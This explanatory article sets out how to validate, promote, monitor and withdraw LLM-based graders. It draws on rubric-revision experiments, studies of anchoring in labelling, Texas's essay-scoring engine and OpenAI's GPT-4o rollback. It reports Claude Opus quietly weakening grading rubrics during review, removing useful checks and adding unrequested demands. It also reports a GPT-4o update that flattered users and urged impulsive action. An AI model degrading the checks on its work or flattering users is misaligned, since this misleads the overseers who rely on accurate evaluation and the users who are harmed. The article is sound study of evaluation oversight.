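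A collapse like this is obvious, but increased leniency is harder to notice. If an upgrade made Grader B as lenient as Grader A, the share of answers it passed would rise from 82.5% to 94%, and the retailer might conclude that its assistant had improved. Only a repeat test on labelled answers would show that the false-pass rate had risen from 5% to 60%.

How much a new model matters depends partly on the rubric. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had three Claude models grade the same security reports. With a human-written checklist of yes-or-no questions, the models passed between 95.8% and 100% of the correct reports. With a general quality scale from 1 to 5, where only a 5 counted as a pass, they passed 12.5%, 56.2% and 79.2%. A grader that depends on how readily the model gives top marks is therefore more likely to change when the model does. MagicSchool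 keeps its full rubrics secret, so we can't tell whether this explains its drop.

### When a model revises the rubric

Teams often ask a language model to review a rubric for gaps and ambiguity, but this ruined several graders in experiments by Asgari and colleagues. The researchers built 12 artificial cloud-computing systems with known security flaws and produced 108 reports on them, of which 36 were correct. A report passed only if the grader answered yes to every question on the checklist.

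The hand-written checklist passed 35 of the 36 correct reports. After Claude Opus reviewed it four times without seeing any labels, it passed only two, and four in a repeat of the experiment. Opus had mostly added demands for advice on fixing the flaws, which the task had never asked for. A strict checklist can also fail many correct reports even when no single question looks unreasonable. If ten questions each wrongly fail 5% of correct reports and their errors are independent, only about 60% of correct reports will pass all ten.

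Another checklist became too lenient. A model wrote the first draft, which passed only 5.6% of the correct reports. Opus revised it once using 36 labelled reports, and it then passed more than 80% of the correct ones. The revision added a question about whether the report mentioned every other real weakness in the system. Later reviews without labels nearly always removed that question, which one review called "the vague completeness check". Before those reviews, the grader caught all 12 reports with an unexpected omission. Afterwards it caught three in one run and one in another.

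Two smaller Claude models caused similar damage, though sometimes less. The questions deleted in review tended to be the most useful ones. Of the 186 deleted, 78 had each been the only question to catch a particular bad report, and only two had contributed to failing a correct one.

The model also could not find the problem by testing itself. When it wrote its own test reports for the strict draft, the judge's verdicts matched the intended ones on at least 71 of 72, because the reports it wrote as correct examples included the same unnecessary advice. An agreement floor can also miss the problem if most of the test reports are flawed. The strict draft failed nearly every report, so it would have scored 89% on a set in which nine out of ten had a flaw. The retailer should therefore calculate agreement on the live mix of answers, even when it tests a revision with planted mistakes.

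Asgari and colleagues then tried four ways of controlling revisions:

- **A regression test** accepts a revision only if results on labelled reports don't get noticeably worse. It rejected every harmful revision in nine of ten series. In the tenth, it accepted one that changed no verdict on the labelled reports but cut the share of correct reports passed elsewhere from 95.8% to 70.8%.
- **A freeze** stops the model from changing questions that came from a person or from labelled data, and blocks new questions that fail more than half of all reports. It kept the question about omissions but let in some new ones that were too strict.
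- **A credit check** gives each question credit for the bad reports it fails and blame for the correct ones, sharing both equally when several questions fail the same report. It blocks new questions that attract blame, as well as the deletion of any question that is the only one to catch a known bad report. It kept out most of the excessive demands, but lost the question about omissions because the labelled data had too few examples of them.
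- **The freeze and the credit check together** kept nine of the ten series within five points of their starting quality.

The combined controls did less well on one of two public datasets with human labels. On summaries of conversations, unchecked review cut the share of correct summaries that passed from 78.4% to 58.8%, and the controls recovered only about half of the loss. All the datasets are small, and Asgari and colleagues wrote the reports and the hand-written checklist themselves. Even so, the retailer has a good reason to treat a grader with any edit to its rubric as a new grader, especially if a model made the edit and nobody has labelled the results.

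### Withdrawing a grader

The retailer should write its withdrawal rule at the same time as its promotion rule, while nobody yet depends on the gate. It can start with changes that end a promotion automatically. AI Eval treats a judge's trusted status as out of date when the model changes, when someone edits the prompt or when the last validation is more than 30 days old. It distinguishes this from a failed validation, because nobody has shown that the new version is worse. By default the tool only warns about an out-of-date status, but a team can set it to count a pass from such a judge as a fail. The 30-day limit is a default with no published evidence behind it.

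If the provider allows it, the retailer can pin the model's version and choose when such a change happens. It can then run the new version in shadow mode beside the old one and promote it only if it meets the dual rule. GitHub changes one major element at a time so that the team knows what caused a difference, and keeps earlier configurations in case it needs to go back. The retailer can't go back to a model the provider has retired, so it should run the comparison before the retirement date.

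Pinning doesn't help when the assistant or the customers' questions change, so experts have to keep labelling. Commey recommends auditing 5–10% of a judge's decisions by hand. A fixed number may be easier to plan. Suppose the experts label 200 released answers a week and the retailer withdraws the grader if they find five or more bad ones. If Grader B works as it did in the shadow run, they would find 1.2 bad answers a week on average, and a false alarm would occur about once every 125 weeks. If B became as lenient as A, they would find about 13 a week on average, and the first week's sample would almost certainly trigger withdrawal.

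The count would also rise if the assistant got worse and the grader stayed the same. The retailer has to act in both cases, but the fix is different, so it should re-run the grader on its stored labelled answers. If the grader gives the same verdicts as before, the fault is probably in the assistant or a new type of question. The experts should also read some of the blocked answers each week, because if the grader became too strict, the released answers would look excellent.

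FeatBit suggests faster triggers for rolling back an AI feature, either a single severe false pass in a production sample or a low pass rate from the judge in two consecutive review periods. A severe false pass is also a good trigger for withdrawing a grader, but the pass rate is less reliable for either purpose. After the upgrade at MagicSchool, a pass-rate rule could have triggered the rollback of a product that had nothing wrong with it.

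Tools can enforce some of these rules. EvalGate, a testing tool for AI agents, blocks a new version of an agent if its quality drops or if the judge no longer agrees sufficiently with people. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a checklist for documenting LLM judges, includes a question about how teams plan to maintain or retire evaluations that change over time.

Withdrawing a grader usually means returning it to shadow mode, which in LiteLLM is done by changing block back to log. Every bad answer it would have blocked is then sent. If the retailer cut its manual checks after the promotion, it needs enough trained staff to restart them that day, or a simpler fallback such as sending all refund questions to support agents. Before the repaired grader can block again, it has to meet the dual rule on newly labelled answers.

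## What an expert's sign-off adds

The dual rule counts Grader B's five false passes the same way whether the answers give slightly wrong delivery dates or tell parents that a recalled car seat is safe. An expert who reads the five answers can tell minor errors from dangerous ones. She might approve the grader for refund questions but insist that support agents keep checking every answer about product safety. Her sign-off records her name, her approval of the grader, the use it covers, and the evidence it is based on.

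"Expert review" can mean three different jobs, and a team that has done one may think it has done them all. In labelling, experts judge a sample of answers, and their verdicts become the reference labels. In error analysis, someone reads the answers where the grader and the experts disagreed and works out why. In approval, someone decides what the grader may do. MagicSchool's team did error analysis without labelling ordinary outputs, while Wu did all three jobs with Claude's help.

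An expert must label answers without knowing the grader's verdicts. Error analysis requires those verdicts, so labelling has to come first. Approval depends more on authority than on having read the answers. The approver has to know, for example, whether enough support agents are on shift to take over blocked questions, and must be able to stop the grader's promotion if there aren't. At the retailer, two senior agents might label, one of them might analyse the errors with the engineer who built the grader, and the head of customer support might approve.

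### The sign-off record

Suppose the retailer has tested Grader B on a larger sample and it now meets both limits. The record might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Grader version | Model version, prompt, rubric, pass mark and preparation code, as frozen for the shadow run |
| Permitted use | Block refund answers in English and hand those questions to an agent; no use on safety questions or at release gates |
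| Evidence | 2,000 answers labelled without sight of the verdicts, 200 of them bad; agreement at least 90%, false-pass rate at most about 8% |
| Known blind spots | Missed 6 of 20 planted answers that left out the rule on sale items |
| Expiry | After 90 days, or at any change to the grader |
| Who can revoke it | Head of customer support, or the duty manager at any hour |
| Approved by | Name, date and any objections that remain open |

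Stating the permitted use keeps people from applying an approval to other uses. Without it, another team could see that the company had "approved" Grader B and use it on Spanish answers. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) calls for further analysis when a bank extends a model beyond its original purpose. It also suggests limiting a model's use or monitoring it more closely if a bank urgently needs it before validation is complete. The guidance isn't binding, and it excludes generative AI as too new and fast-changing, so it is only an analogy for LLM judges.

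The evidence field should let a stranger judge both the grader and the labels. Spurthi Tallam, a software engineer writing in the Hindustan Times, wants buyers of AI systems to ask who judged the outputs, what qualified them, whether they had seen a model's suggestions and how they settled disagreements.

The 90 days in the example are arbitrary. A course text quoted in *Discord Channel Fetcher with Thread Support* recommends labelling a few more outputs regularly, for example weekly, and recalculating the judge's error rates. If the retailer does this, the expiry date matters less, but it still protects customers if the checks stop without anyone noticing.

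### Critique shadowing

Before anyone can approve a grader, somebody has to turn an expert's standard into instructions for it. Hamel Husain describes a method for this, which he calls critique shadowing, in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, a guide on his website, hamel.dev. Despite the name, the method doesn't require shadow mode. It works as follows:

1. The team chooses a principal domain expert, the person whose judgement matters most to the product. For a support chatbot, this might be the director of customer service.
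2. It collects examples that cover the product's features, the situations that arise and the kinds of people who use it. A language model may invent the users' questions, but the real product has to answer them.
3. The expert passes or fails each answer and writes a critique that a new employee could understand. Husain starts with about 30 examples and continues until he sees no new kinds of failure.
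4. The team fixes any obvious faults in the product.
5. It puts some of the critiques into the judge's prompt as examples, compares the judge's verdicts with the expert's, and revises the prompt until they agree closely enough.
6. It uses the judge to find where failures are concentrated, and repeats the process periodically and whenever something important changes, such as the model.

Husain prefers pass or fail to a five-point scale because it is unclear what to do about a score of 3. With pass or fail, the expert also has to decide which faults matter.

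He used the method at the software company Honeycomb on a feature that turns plain-English questions into queries. The expert, Phillip Carter, failed one query that was supposed to find the slowest trace. It found the longest duration but didn't group the data by trace, so it couldn't identify which trace was slowest. After three rounds of revision, Carter and the judge agreed more than 90% of the time. About half the examples were bad, so a judge that passed everything would have agreed with him only about half the time.

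Reading the judge's reasoning made Carter realise that he had been inconsistent about some edge cases. That was useful to him, but some of the 90% agreement may have come from Carter moving towards the judge. The spreadsheet Husain sent him included the judge's verdict and critique for each query, and Husain doesn't say whether Carter made up his own mind before reading them. The retailer could build its grader this way and then measure it on fresh answers, with the verdicts hidden from the experts.

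### One expert or several

Critique shadowing relies on one expert. *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (2025), also on hamel.dev, recommends that most small and medium-sized companies appoint a "benevolent dictator" who listens to colleagues but has the final word on quality. This prevents conflicting labels and drawn-out discussion. If a company seems to need five experts to judge one interaction, the product's scope may be a problem, according to the guide.

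Another expert could reasonably reverse two of the sample verdicts in Husain's guide, which shows how much a verdict depends on who gives it. In one, the expert passes an assistant that cancels a customer's flight without asking for confirmation, despite calling this a critical oversight in the critique. In the other, an assistant fails, partly for a lack of empathy, after telling a locked-out user to reset his password.

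A single expert's occasional slips can also greatly inflate a grader's measured false-pass rate. Suppose she mislabels 2% of answers at random. Out of 1,000 answers, she will label about 18 of the 900 good ones as bad. Grader B will correctly pass about 16 of those, but they will count as false passes, raising its measured false-pass rate from 5% to about 18%. If three experts label every answer and the majority decides, only about 0.1% of the labels will be wrong and the measured rate will be about 6%, assuming their slips are independent.

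Several labels per answer also help to explain disagreements. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), a paper on whether LLM judges respond to the right differences between texts, reports that the original plan was to use two annotators and a third to settle disputes. Instead, all three labelled everything independently, which made it possible to tell systematic disagreement from noise. If Ana disagrees with her colleagues about scattered answers, she is probably making slips, but if she disagrees whenever a customer has opened the box, she reads the policy differently.

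A majority vote can't settle what the policy should be. Tallam gives the example of a public-service chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a scheme but leaves out the deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because the rules are right, and another fails it because the citizen would apply too late. Tallam argues that the institution, not the labellers, has to decide such questions. The retailer can therefore give one person the power to interpret the refund policy and have several people apply it independently. If the retailer has only one expert, she can relabel 50 of the answers a month later, without seeing her first verdicts, to check at least how consistent she is.

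### When the grader's verdict comes first

A qualified expert can read every answer and still give a worthless approval, because people tend to stay close to a judgement they have already seen, an effect psychologists call anchoring. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured its effect on labelling in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowd workers and more than 7,000 annotations.

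In the main experiment, the workers read 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccines. For each excerpt, they decided which of 20 themes applied, such as mistrust or a wish to get back to normal. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. One group worked unaided. Three other groups saw GPT-4's choices, one as a list of suggested tags, one as the same list with a note that it came from AI, and one as highlights already on the form.

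| | Unaided | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people also chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's F1 score against the people's labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The F1 score combines the share of GPT-4's labels that were correct with the share of the correct labels it found, and a perfect score is 1. GPT-4's score rose by 0.32 when plain text suggestions influenced the reference labels, even though its answers were the same. The number of excerpts labeled with one theme, basing vaccine decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19.

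The workers with suggestions were no faster than the unaided group and felt more confident. Both groups did about equally well on questions that tested whether they understood the task, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain the result. But Schroeder and colleagues chose a subjective task and didn't use experts. The effect is probably smaller for refund periods, which an expert can look up.

A model's suggestions can sway experts too. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four policy experts to assign topics to interviews about AI policy in India. The experts' agreement with the model averaged a kappa of 0.44 when they worked alone and 0.72 when they saw its choices. They also worked more than twice as fast with the suggestions. In an earlier stage, the two experts who started from the model's list of topics settled on 12, while the two who worked without it settled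 on 27. These numbers are rough because there were only four experts, but the difference in topic counts suggests that an expert who starts from a grader's verdicts may notice fewer new kinds of mistake.

If the retailer's experts see Grader A's verdicts and accept 60% of those they would otherwise have overruled, they will catch only 24 of its 60 false passes and 8 of its 20 false fails. Grader A's measured agreement rate will then rise from 92% to 97%, and its measured false-pass rate will fall from 60% to 32%.

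Telling experts to be careful may not help much. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment in which people sorted images by their proportions of dark and light cells. When a simulated AI gave wrong advice, people made errors 35% of the time, or 32% if they had been warned, compared with 4% for people without the AI. But in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students corrected many of a model's mistakes, including 99 irrelevant tweets that it had labelled as comments. Experts who can see the grader's verdicts can therefore find errors, but they will probably undercount them.

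### Blind labelling

The remedy is to hide the grader's verdict until the expert has recorded her own. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), a study of false claims that language models make about their users, describes a typical procedure. An annotator labelled 400 of about 144,000 claims using the same information the judge had received. The screen hid the judge's label, its reasoning and the name of the model that made the claim. The claims were in random order, so their position revealed nothing about them. The retailer should also mix the planted answers and any extra fails in with the other answers, because an expert who knows she has a batch of fails will expect bad answers.

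*RobustMAD* (2026), a benchmark for AI assistants that look for anomalies, did not have experts score answers blind, because assigning five scores to each answer was considered too laborious. Instead, five experts saw the judge's score and explanation for each of 370 questions and said whether they agreed. None of them had worked on the benchmark's reference answers, but seeing the judge's score could still influence them. A single blind pass or fail label for each answer would have taken less effort than five scores and kept the experts' labels independent of the judge.

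Experts can still learn from the grader after making their own judgements. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators saw a language model's labels only after they had first judged the examples themselves, and the model had found some examples that people had missed. The retailer can also show its expert the grader's labels afterwards if it keeps both her original and revised labels and calculates agreement from the originals. She should also re-examine some answers on which she and the grader agreed, because if she reconsiders only the disagreements, every label she changes will move towards the grader's.

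*How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* raises a more serious difficulty. Blind labelling leaves experts without support on complicated answers, so they overlook facts and their standards shift as they read. The paper proposes that experts list the information a good answer needs, and that a language model check whether each answer contains it. For a question about returning an item, the list might include the thirty-day limit and the exception for sale items. This method uses the expert's knowledge without showing her a verdict, but it is better for checking facts than tone.

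### A grade the teacher hadn't seen

Steven Swanson, an engineering teacher, faced a similar problem with a grading tool he started building after two days of school trips left him with about 450 ungraded assignments (Swanson, 2026, *I Built an AI Grading Tool*). The tool drafted a grade and a comment for each assignment, and a feature called auto-return could send them to the student before Swanson had looked at them. A student later thanked him for an encouraging comment that had led the student to redo his work, but Swanson had never seen the comment.

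The comment was accurate, so testing the grader's agreement with Swanson would not have revealed a problem. But it troubled him that the student thought his teacher had made a judgement when he hadn't. In April 2026 he removed auto-return, which demoted the grader to adviser, in the terms used for the retailer. He now checks each draft against the work and the rubric, and edits, overrides or rejects it before anything goes back.

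Swanson says review has to mean more than glancing at a score and clicking approve. But his new dashboard still shows him the AI's grade first, which could anchor his own. He could grade 20 of the 450 assignments before opening the AI's drafts and see how often he disagreed. His students also catch errors. They have come to him to get points back when the tool took them off because a screenshot cut off part of the work, which has happened sometimes. He finds they challenge the AI more readily than they would challenge him.

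### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, despite doubts among its expert testers. OpenAI was evaluating a whole model, not a grader in shadow mode, but it faced the same kind of choice between trusting good metrics and heeding its experts' doubts. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the fullest account of the case.

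OpenAI trains such updates partly by scoring the model's responses with several reward signals and making high-scoring responses more likely. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially assessed that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

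The offline evaluations in areas such as mathematics, coding and personality generally looked good. The few users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users, and OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although it had discussed the risk. Its expert testers, experienced model designers who spend time talking to each new model, didn't explicitly report sycophancy. Some were more worried about a change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

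OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based on those impressions alone. OpenAI launched it because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". In its account, OpenAI writes only that "we" decided, without naming anyone or saying whether a tester could have stopped the launch.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see a problem, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the rollback.

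OpenAI then promised to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch. Problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability or a bad personality could block a release, even if the A/B tests looked good and the only evidence was a proxy measure or testers' impressions. The company also said it would give expert testing more weight, add sycophancy tests, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates. It published these commitments days after the rollback, when it was too early to know whether it would keep them. Willison (2025), who had found the first statement thin, compared the longer one to a good postmortem of an outage. The longer statement is still the company's own account, and it gives no test scores.

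The A/B tests were not fully independent of the training, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and then used the same kind of ratings to judge the tests. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model will do well in both training and the tests. The testers had a chance of noticing the problem because they were comparing the model with OpenAI's written principles and their own experience.

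But one launch can't show that experts' impressions are better than metrics in general. We don't know how often OpenAI's testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. If they had felt uneasy about half of those, their unease would be weak evidence against any particular update. Their unease was also too vague for anyone to know what to fix. OpenAI could have asked the testers for examples and then checked a larger sample of responses for the same fault. If a support agent tells the retailer that the answers Grader B passes sound pushy, the head of support can do the same before she signs.

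### Slow, inconsistent and open to pressure

Relying on two automatic thresholds instead of an expert's approval wouldn't remove expert inconsistency, because the thresholds compare the grader with labels that experts supplied. Approval also needn't take long, because it happens once for each version of the grader, not once for each answer. A manager might still object that experts give way when a launch date is near, whereas a computer applies the thresholds regardless of the date.

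Pressure on the expert is harder to deal with. The retailer can limit its effect by letting her refuse a grader that meets the dual rule but not approve one that fails it. A manager who pressures her can then remove her extra check, but can't get a failing grader approved. The Federal Reserve guidance says that people who challenge a model need enough expertise, independence and standing in the organisation to bring about changes. The engineer who built the grader isn't independent, and neither is a manager whose bonus depends on cutting the number of support agents.

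An expert with a veto could also keep a useful grader in shadow mode forever. Wu feared that builders might do the same out of caution. The retailer can require the expert to name the type of answer that worries her, the result that would satisfy her and a date for the test. For example, if she doubts that the grader catches missing exceptions, the team can collect more answers with that fault, and her objection lapses if the grader meets the limit on them. An expert who, like OpenAI's testers, can't yet say what is wrong should still get a few days to look for examples.

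## Cases in which graders were trusted too early

An organisation trusts a grader too early when it gives the grader more authority than the evidence supports at the time. If the retailer tests Grader B only on English answers and then lets it block Spanish ones, the decision is premature even if B turns out to be good at Spanish. A grader promoted on good evidence can still go wrong long afterwards, for example when a vendor upgrades the model behind it, as happened at MagicSchool.

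To tell the two apart, we need to know what the organisation tested beforehand, what it left untested, who approved the grader and how people discovered the errors. There seems to be no public record of these details for a grader that blocks an AI product's outputs. Similar questions came up about OpenAI's GPT-4o release, but they concerned a whole model rather than a grader. The better-documented cases come from school tests and coding benchmarks.

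### An essay engine in Texas

Students in Texas take the state's STAAR tests from third grade to high school. A low score can put a student in a remedial class or delay graduation. The state also uses the results to rate schools from A to F, and can replace the elected board of a district whose schools keep failing. A 2023 redesign gave the tests six or seven times as many questions that students answer in writing. Mike Morath, the state's education commissioner, had told lawmakers as early as 2022 that having software do much of the scoring would keep the new test within budget, according to The Austin Chronicle. The state had therefore included the savings in its plan before the software's main trial.

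The state calls the software an automated scoring engine, and it isn't an LLM judge. For each question, it learns from about 3,000 answers that people have already scored. It then uses features of the writing, such as spelling, sentence variety and meaning, to predict the score a person would give.

People scored every written answer on the spring 2023 STAAR tests in Texas. After the results had gone out, the Texas Education Agency had an automated scoring engine score the same answers. ESC Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts* (2024), a guide from a regional support centre for schools, says the engine matched a human score exactly at least as often as two humans matched each other. The study also compared results for male, female, Black, Hispanic and white students. It resembled a shadow run because the answers were real and the engine's scores affected nobody. But the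 test was already over, so the study couldn't show how the engine and the human scorers would work together during a live one.

*Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (Texas Education Agency, 2023) requires the scoring engine to agree with people as often as people agree with each other, and to produce a similar spread of scores. The agency ran a study, concluded that the engine met both criteria, and put it into use. Hays Free Press quotes a statement from the study that its results were expected to generalize.

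The engine first scored live tests in December 2023. San Antonio Report describes these as retakes, so the first students the engine graded were weaker on average than those in the spring study. People checked about a quarter of the answers, and their scores replaced the engine's. The state also cut its human scoring staff by about two-thirds. The Texas Tribune (2024) reports a drop from 6,000 temporary scorers to fewer than 2,000, while The Austin Chronicle reports a drop of almost 10,000 from about 15,000. The agency estimated that it saved about $9.8 million.

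### The rise in zeros

The December results alarmed many teachers. About eight in ten written answers on the English II exam scored zero, according to Texas AFT, a teachers' union. The share had been about a quarter in spring 2023, when only humans scored the answers. The agency attributed the difference to the number of students retaking the exam.

That explanation probably accounts for only part of the rise. Defender Network reports that 19% of first-time high-school test takers and half of those retaking the test scored zero on their essays in spring 2023. If everyone in December had been retaking the test and had done as well as the spring retakers, about 50% would have scored zero, not 80%. We can't tell from these figures whether the December questions were harder, the students were weaker than the spring retakers, or the engine was too strict.

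District officials had few ways to check the scores. In *December 2023 STAAR Extended Constructed Responses* (Texas Education Agency, 2024), a letter sent in March 2024, the agency let them make appointments to view essays that had scored zero. Citing the security of questions it might reuse, the agency said officials could not ask about scoring, have the rubric explained or request a rescore during the viewings.

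The complaints continued after the spring 2024 tests. Dallas's superintendent said that 45% to 50% of students, depending on grade level, had scored zero on written answers. The agency told NBC DFW that the cause was a new rubric, which gives zero to any off-topic answer, even a grammatically perfect one. The rubric can explain a rise in zeros only if it took effect between the two tests being compared, but other evidence supports the agency more strongly.

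During the spring 2024 tests, human scorers read a random sample of about one in ten of the essays that the engine could score, without seeing the engine's scores. *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, the agency's technical report, compares the two sets of scores for eight grade levels. At every level, people gave zero for an essay's ideas more often than the engine did. For fifth-graders, people gave zero to 47% of the essays and the engine to 38%. If the same people had scored all the essays that the engine could score, there would probably have been more zeros for ideas.

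This comparison leaves out another source of zeros. Fixed rules gave a zero to any essay that had fewer than nine words, mostly copied the reading passage or the question, or gave an answer such as "I don't know". These rules gave zeros to about one essay in ten, or roughly 320,000, and those essays didn't go to human scorers. About five weeks before the spring tests, the agency had told districts in its letter that people scored answers with just a few words or mostly copied text, though the letter described the December system.

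Most of those zeros were probably right, since an eight-word essay can't score much. But the rules' scores were final, and the random sample didn't include any of the essays they caught. Reading 1,000 of those essays would have taken little effort and put an upper limit on the number of false fails.

### How well the engine matched people

An essay's final score is made up of up to 6 points for ideas and up to 4 for conventions such as grammar and spelling. In the random sample, the engine's score for each part exactly matched the human score on only 49–61% of essays, depending on the grade and the part. It came within one point on 87–93%. Its weighted kappa with the human scores was 0.81–0.92, above the floor of 0.70 used in essay scoring, and the differences in mean scores were also within the usual limit.

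Despite its exact match of 49%, the engine was about as good as another human reader by the agency's own standard. Two people read each essay in the sample, and their individual scores matched 60–74% of the time on a shorter scale of 0 to 3 or 0 to 2. The engine contains two models, one to imitate each reader. The first matched its reader 61–71% of the time and the second 64–76%.

The state also sensibly limited the engine's role by sending essays to human scorers when the engine's confidence in its score was low. The engine exactly matched the human score on only 27–50% of those essays, so the low confidence was justified.

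Some problems appeared only in live use. The agency had planned to retrain the models on fresh human scores from the spring test. When it retrained them a few days after testing closed, it could use scores for only 17% of the essays in the random sample, and 6% in English II. The report recommends getting human scores back sooner. Cambium Assessment, which supplies the engine, carried out this evaluation under the agency's direction, so neither the evaluator nor the approver was independent.

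The published measures also don't show how often the engine got the most important decision wrong by putting a student on the wrong side of a pass mark. They show only how close the scores were. A one-point error that hardly matters in the middle of a performance level can keep a student at the edge out of a normal class.

### What the rescore requests show

Districts and parents can ask for a person to rescore a student's answers. *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) is the original report of the latest number of requests for the spring reading tests. *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (The Dallas Morning News, 2025) gives the number of scores raised in 2025.

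| Spring test | Rescore requests | Scores raised | Share raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,758 | – | – |
| 2025 | About 21,600 | Nearly 6,200 by late July, with reviews continuing | 28% |
| 2026 | 64,489 | More than 13,300 | About 21% |

Dallas alone said it had sent in more than 4,600 answers for 2024 and that about 43% had gained points. That is more than the statewide total, so the two counts must use different units or cover different periods.

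Districts choose which tests to send for rescoring, so the last column comes from a non-random sample and doesn't measure the engine's overall error rate. They pay $50 for each test whose score doesn't change. In 2026 Dallas sent more than 5,100 tests and 34% went up, so it would owe about $168,000 for the rest. The fee gives districts a reason to look for essays that seem underscored and for students just below a higher level.

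Results vary widely depending on which tests a district sends in for rescoring. In KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026), Northside, a San Antonio district, reports using its own modelling to pick 60 tests from one school, and three of them reached a higher level. Somerset sent in four, and three went up. Schertz-Cibolo-Universal City sent in 597, and scores changed on 29% of the grade 3 to 8 tests and 8% of the high school tests. North East looked at its students' scores and sent in none.

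Scores also can't fall when Texas rescores an essay. Suppose the engine and human readers are equally strict and give the same score to 56% of essays. If people rescored a random set, they would give 22% of the essays a higher score and 22% a lower one. Texas would raise the first group's scores and leave the second group's alone, so it would report 22% raised and none lowered. That is close to the real figure for 2026, even though the engine in this example is no harsher than the human readers.

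The same rule hides false passes, because nobody pays to have a generous score reviewed and a reviewer couldn't lower it anyway. The 2024 random sample did show some generous scoring. On one short reading question for third-graders, the engine's average was 0.91 out of 2, compared with 0.81 from people, a difference close to the allowed limit.

Menchaca reports that computers had first graded 58% of the scores raised in 2026, and people the other 42%. This may seem to show that the engine is worse, but it also does most of the scoring. In spring 2024 it gave about 72% of the final scores. If its share was similar in 2026, a human score was nearly twice as likely as a machine score to end up being raised:

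(42 / 28) / (58 / 72) ≈ 1.9

That doesn't show that people are worse graders either, because they get the essays the engine is least confident about, and even two human readers agree less often than usual on those. To compare the two fairly, the state would need people to rescore random samples of both engine-scored and human-scored essays, and would need to let scores go up or down.

### The agency's defence and the third-grade results

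The agency says that having humans score every essay would take four to five times as many scorers, cost another $15 million to $20 million a year and delay the results. According to KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026), which reprints Menchaca's report, reviews changed the scores of less than 0.5% of open-ended answers on the reading tests. Neither this figure nor the 21% is an error rate, because nobody reviewed most of the answers. The agency also told The Austin Chronicle that it pauses scoring if an engine doesn't match human scoring well enough, then reprograms the engine and rescores the affected answers.

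Several districts sued the state, partly over the engine, and lost in July 2025. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that a rescore can show whether the engine and a person agreed, but not which was right. That is true of a single essay, but the state's own rules replace the engine's score with a human's whenever both exist, so the state already treats the human score as the reference. A large and consistent gap between the two scores across many essays would therefore count against the engine.

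There may have been such a gap in third grade in 2025. Dallas submitted roughly 450 third-grade tests for rescoring, and 85% came back higher. In nearly 40% of cases, the score rose by at least four points out of ten. Statewide, about 70% of the third-grade tests submitted went up, compared with 28% for all grades. An agency official told another district that such discrepancies reflected the scoring scale and the natural variability in judging writing, but natural variability doesn't explain why scores rose so much more often in third grade.

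Districts may have been unusually good at finding underscored third-grade essays, or human scorers may have given many of those essays their original scores. The spring 2024 sample doesn't suggest that the problem existed then, since the engine's average for third-grade essays was 3.4 out of 10 and the human average was 3.5. The agency says it compares the engine with human scorers throughout the testing period, but districts drew attention to the 2025 scores by asking for rescores.

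At one Dallas high school, correcting the errors raised the scores on 22 of the 59 tests sent in for rescoring and moved seven students from failing English to passing, which let one of them stay in a basketball class. The principal doubted that parents at the school, most of whom have low incomes, would have risked $50 on a rescore themselves.

People still disagree about whether Texas trusted its engine too early. The evidence from 2023 and 2024 supports the claim that the engine scored most essays about as well as another reader. It doesn't justify failing students just below a pass mark without a human check of the engine's scores. December 2023 was also arguably too early because the state had tested the engine on a spring population, then first used it on students retaking the exam. David DeMatthews, a professor of educational policy at the University of Texas, considers the rescores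 worrying but not decisive. He is more concerned that people will stop checking the engine over time.

The state has since limited the engine's authority in the cases where errors matter most. A new law requires people to rescore certain reading tests, without waiting for a request, from the 2027–28 school year. The agency started early, as it announced in *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*. Since December 2025, it has rescored the essays of any student one point short of a higher level, at no charge. This affected 23% of Northside's reading tests in grades 3 to 8 in 2026. The change may have helped lower the share of requests that succeeded, since many of the cases most likely to succeed no longer needed a request. Officials in one district said they had moved on to students two points short.

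Another correction in September 2026 is easy to confuse with these. The Texas Tribune reports that about 27,200 students gained credit after experts reviewed answers of a word, a number or a short phrase. The agency says its scoring engine had graded none of those answers. The original rules were too rigid, and an expert might now accept "ferst" for "first", for example. A much simpler grader had wrongly failed these answers, so the correction is not evidence of how well the engine scores essays.

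### Wrong scores in Massachusetts

NBC10 Boston reported in 2025 that AI scoring had given wrong scores to about 1,400 of roughly 750,000 essays on Massachusetts's MCAS tests. The state's testing contractor blamed a temporary technical problem and rescored the essays. A teacher in Lowell had reported the problem over the summer, after reading students' essays and seeing that the preliminary scores made no sense.

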